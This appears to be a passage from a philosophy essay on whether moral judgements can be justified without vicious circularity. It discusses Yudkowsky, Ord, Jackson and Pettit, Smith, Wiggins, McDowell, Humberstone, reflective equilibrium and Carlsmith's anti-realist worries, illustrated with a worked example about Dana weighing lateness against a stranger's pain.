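In a comment on the second post, the philosopher Toby Ord asked what picks out the right function from all the others. He imagined Mary, who cares only about her own pleasure but would come to care about everyone's if she heard certain arguments, and asked whether "right" for Mary means what maximises her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's starting point includes how she would respond to arguments, so "right" may well mean what maximises everyone's pleasure. In *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, he answers the question "Which computation?" by pointing to the one your brain performs when you try to figure out what you should do.

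On this view, a person's psychology picks out the function without being one of the things the function measures. Suppose we define a "span" as the present height of a certain tree. If the tree grows, it becomes taller than a span, but the length of a span stays the same. In the same way, Dana's present values could fix what she means by "right", and a pill that changed her values couldn't change that meaning.

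We still need to decide which influences on Mary count as arguments and which are more like the pill. Ord suggested asking what she would value if she had access to all relevant arguments. Yudkowsky replied that calling arguments "relevant" already assumes a distinction between influences we approve of and influences we don't, and that a person might reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order. Any choice of ideal conditions is therefore a moral judgement. If we try to avoid that judgement by letting the idealised function decide what counts as ideal, the definition "either doesn't halt, or outputs anything". The townspeople who wanted only whatever was right had the same problem. Yudkowsky instead starts with the judgements people make now, without calling them ideal, and works forward from there.

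The circle is harmless as a definition because present judgements give it a fixed starting point, but it is weaker as a justification. Yudkowsky admits to a "justificational strange loop", in which we use our moral sense to examine our moral sense. He thinks this is unavoidable, and points out that we can still reject any particular intuition by appealing to the others. But he thinks asking why the whole function is right is like asking why 4 = 4.

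Ben's brain may pick out a different function from Dana's. When Dana says it's right to keep the promise and Ben says it isn't, both could then be correct, each about their own function, and they wouldn't be contradicting each other. Yudkowsky hopes that humans are similar enough for most of their disagreements to be about what a roughly shared function implies. If three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it, Yudkowsky would say that fairness is everyone getting a third, but the psychopath could define his own word just as firmly.

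Michael Smith is unsatisfied by the reply that we dislike even the versions of ourselves in other possible worlds who don't care about justice, since he thinks those versions would dislike us too. Lewis made a similar complaint about tying the meaning of "value" to our actual dispositions. He thought this made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it. Yudkowsky's proposal deals well with the pill, which changes one person's desires, but it doesn't show that Dana's function is better than Ben's.

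### Defining moral words together

These accounts are all attempts to find something outside Dana's preference that could support it. The remaining option is to deny the fourth premise, that nothing explains or justifies itself. Hardly anyone thinks a single judgement can do so, but several philosophers have argued that some circles of definitions or judgements are harmless.

If we define a wrong act as one that deserves blame, we may find that we can't explain what deserving blame means without mentioning wrongness. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit propose defining all the moral words at once. We first collect the claims that people accept about them. Some of these connect moral words with each other, some connect them with non-moral facts (such as that torture for fun is wrong), and some connect moral judgements with what people are motivated to do. We then replace each moral word with a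 variable and look for a set of properties that makes all the claims true. "Right" names the property assigned to its variable. This is like solving the equations for the couple who cared about each other's utility.

Suppose, to keep things small, that "right" and "wrong" are the only moral words, that every choice is between two options, and that there are no ties. People accept three claims:

1. One option is right and the other is wrong.
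2. Torturing someone for fun is wrong.
3. It is right to keep a promise if breaking it would only spare a stranger an hour's pain.

Replacing "right" with x and "wrong" with y gives "one option has x and the other has y", and so on. We can now test some pairs of properties, assuming that Dana's function ranks torture low:

| x | y | Fits claim 1 | Fits claim 2 | Fits claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
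| Leaves less pain than the alternative | Leaves more pain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaves more pain than the alternative | Leaves less pain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranks higher on Dana's function | Ranks lower | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks lower on Dana's function | Ranks higher | Yes | No | No |

Only the third pair fits all three claims. The definition contains no moral words, so it is no longer circular. But only claim 3 rules out the first pair, and claim 3 is the judgement that Ben rejects, so the method can't justify it. Jackson and Pettit rely on the claims that people would accept after long discussion and criticism, so their method again depends on the hope that people would eventually agree.

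Michael Smith objected in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that more than one set of properties may fit the network. In his colour analogy, red things look red, orange things look orange, and orange lies between red and yellow. If we replace every colour word with a variable, we get "x things look x, y things look y, and y lies between x and z". Red, orange and yellow fit this description, but so do yellow, green and blue. If most of what we believe about right, wrong and blame only connects them with one another, the moral network will have the same problem. In the small example, claim 1 alone fits every row of the table, including the rows that swap right and wrong.

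Jackson and Pettit can reply that claims such as the one about torture tie moral words to things we can describe without using moral words. Each claim rules out some of the rival sets. A circle of definitions is acceptable if it has enough of these ties to leave only one solution. But people agree most about easy cases like torture, which many theories get right, and disagree about the cases that would decide between those theories.

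### Circles that are still informative

David Wiggins and John McDowell leave moral words in their accounts. This makes the accounts circular in a similar way to the claim that a thing is red if and only if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. We couldn't use that claim to teach "red" to someone who had never seen colours, because "looks red" contains the word. But the claim isn't trivial, because it connects being red with how things look. Having a mass of two kilograms has no such connection.

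Wiggins argued in *A Sensible Subjectivism* (1987) that we can say something similar about value. Roughly, a thing is good if it makes a certain kind of approval appropriate, and we can't fully describe that approval without mentioning goodness. Similarly, a joke is funny if amusement is an appropriate response to it, and amusement is the response of finding something funny. Wiggins wanted to show how a property and a response depend on each other and how people refine both by discussing examples, which doesn't require defining the property in other terms.

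The comparison with colour has a limit, which McDowell discussed in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985). A tomato just causes people to see red, but a kind act is supposed to *merit* approval. Danger is a better comparison in this respect, because people can fear something that doesn't merit fear. Including merit makes the account of value more plausible but less helpful. We can find out whether a tomato looks red by showing it to people, but we have to do some moral thinking to find out whether keeping a promise merits approval.

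Lloyd Humberstone distinguishes two kinds of circularity. An account is *analytically* circular if it uses the concept it is an account of. It is *inferentially* circular if using it to find out whether the concept applies to something requires already knowing whether it does. The account of red is analytically circular because it mentions looking red, but it isn't inferentially circular, since we can ask people how the tomato looks before we know what colour it is.

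We can apply this to two accounts of rightness:

- An act is right if and only if fully informed people would judge it right. This is analytically circular, but we could in principle find out what such people would judge without first knowing whether the act is right.
- An act is right if and only if people with good moral judgement would judge it right. If we can recognise good moral judgement only by checking that a person's verdicts are correct, this account is inferentially circular as well, and we can't use it to settle anything.

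So an analytically circular account can be worth having if we have some other way to tell whether its condition holds, but that doesn't make it true. The first account is usable, but it would give the wrong verdicts if informed people turned out to be cruel. McDowell's account avoids that problem, and we can use it when we can argue about what merits approval without assuming the verdict in question, which is often possible. For example, someone might persuade Dana that her friend's feelings merit more concern by reminding her how she felt when somebody kept *her* waiting.

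### Fitting a curve to judgements

That kind of argument uses some of Dana's judgements to change others. John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium, and Nelson Goodman had earlier described something similar for the rules of logic. We start with judgements about particular cases, look for a principle or function that fits most of them, and use it to correct the rest. If we are surer of a judgement than of the function, we change the function instead, much as Portmore adjusts both verdicts and rankings. We continue until the judgements and the function fit together.

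Suppose Dana asks herself how much pain she would have to spare a stranger to justify arriving late:

| Minutes late | Minutes of pain that would justify it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 |
| 50 | 100 |

The rule "twice as many minutes of pain as minutes late" fits every answer except the one for 40 minutes, where it gives 80 and Dana said 50. Dana also notices that she required less pain to justify being 40 minutes late than 30. She remembers that she was picturing a crying child in the 40-minute case and a quiet adult in the others. She might decide that the crying misled her and change 50 to 80, or that a child's pain matters more and add the stranger's age to the function.

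If she changes 50 to 80, she is using a function supported by her judgements to correct one of them. This circle isn't vicious, because the support for the correction comes from her other four answers and her view that crying doesn't make pain worse, not from the answer she is correcting.

Dana could instead keep all five answers and draw a smooth curve through them. If t is the number of minutes late, this formula fits every answer exactly:

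minutes of pain = 2t + 0.0005(t − 10)(t − 20)(t − 30)(t − 50)

But it also implies that being 60 minutes late takes 420 minutes of pain to justify, and being on time takes 150 minutes. Scientists avoid curves like this because measurements contain errors, and a curve that follows every error usually predicts new measurements badly. They accept a slightly worse fit to get a simpler curve.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why an anti-realist should do the same in ethics. An anti-realist thinks there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes. On this view, Dana's answers don't measure anything, so they can't contain errors in the scientist's sense. Why shouldn't she keep all five answers without fitting a curve to them, and decide what to do about being an hour late if it ever happens?

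Carlsmith considers several replies. A slaveholder could have refused to examine his judgements in the same way, but the anti-realist still has to explain what would make those judgements wrong. A simple function would guide Dana in new cases, but she will usually have an intuition about those too. Some people may like their values to be orderly, but then ethics would be a hobby like collecting stamps, and it would be hard to see why philosophers refuse to accept any inconsistency instead of weighing it against other things they care about. Another reply is that consistent people can't be led through a series of trades that leaves them poorer. In a second essay, Carlsmith allows that order and avoiding such losses may both play some part, but he doesn't think they fully explain why ethics matters to him.

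Dana's table suggests a modest reason. Looking for a simple rule helped her notice that a stranger's crying had affected her answer, although she doesn't think it should. She can care about this without believing in independent moral facts, because the standard she failed to meet was her own. Carlsmith gives a similar example. Many people think it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit when the money could save a distant child, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. Someone who holds these views can go on rescuing nearby children and buying suits, but she would be treating the cases differently while believing that no difference between them matters morally.

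This reason doesn't always favour the simpler curve. If Dana thought carefully about all five answers and still accepted each one, a realist could say that one was probably a mistake, but an anti-realist would have much less reason to say so.

Ben can also reach reflective equilibrium. He thinks that any amount of pain, however brief, justifies being late, and a very simple function fits all his answers. Carlsmith worries that if moral truth is just whatever we would accept after enough reflection, then reflection that ended in "maximize bricks!" would make maximizing bricks right. To show that Ben is mistaken, Dana would need a reason to trust her starting judgements more than his. The coherence of her judgements doesn't give her one, because his are coherent too.
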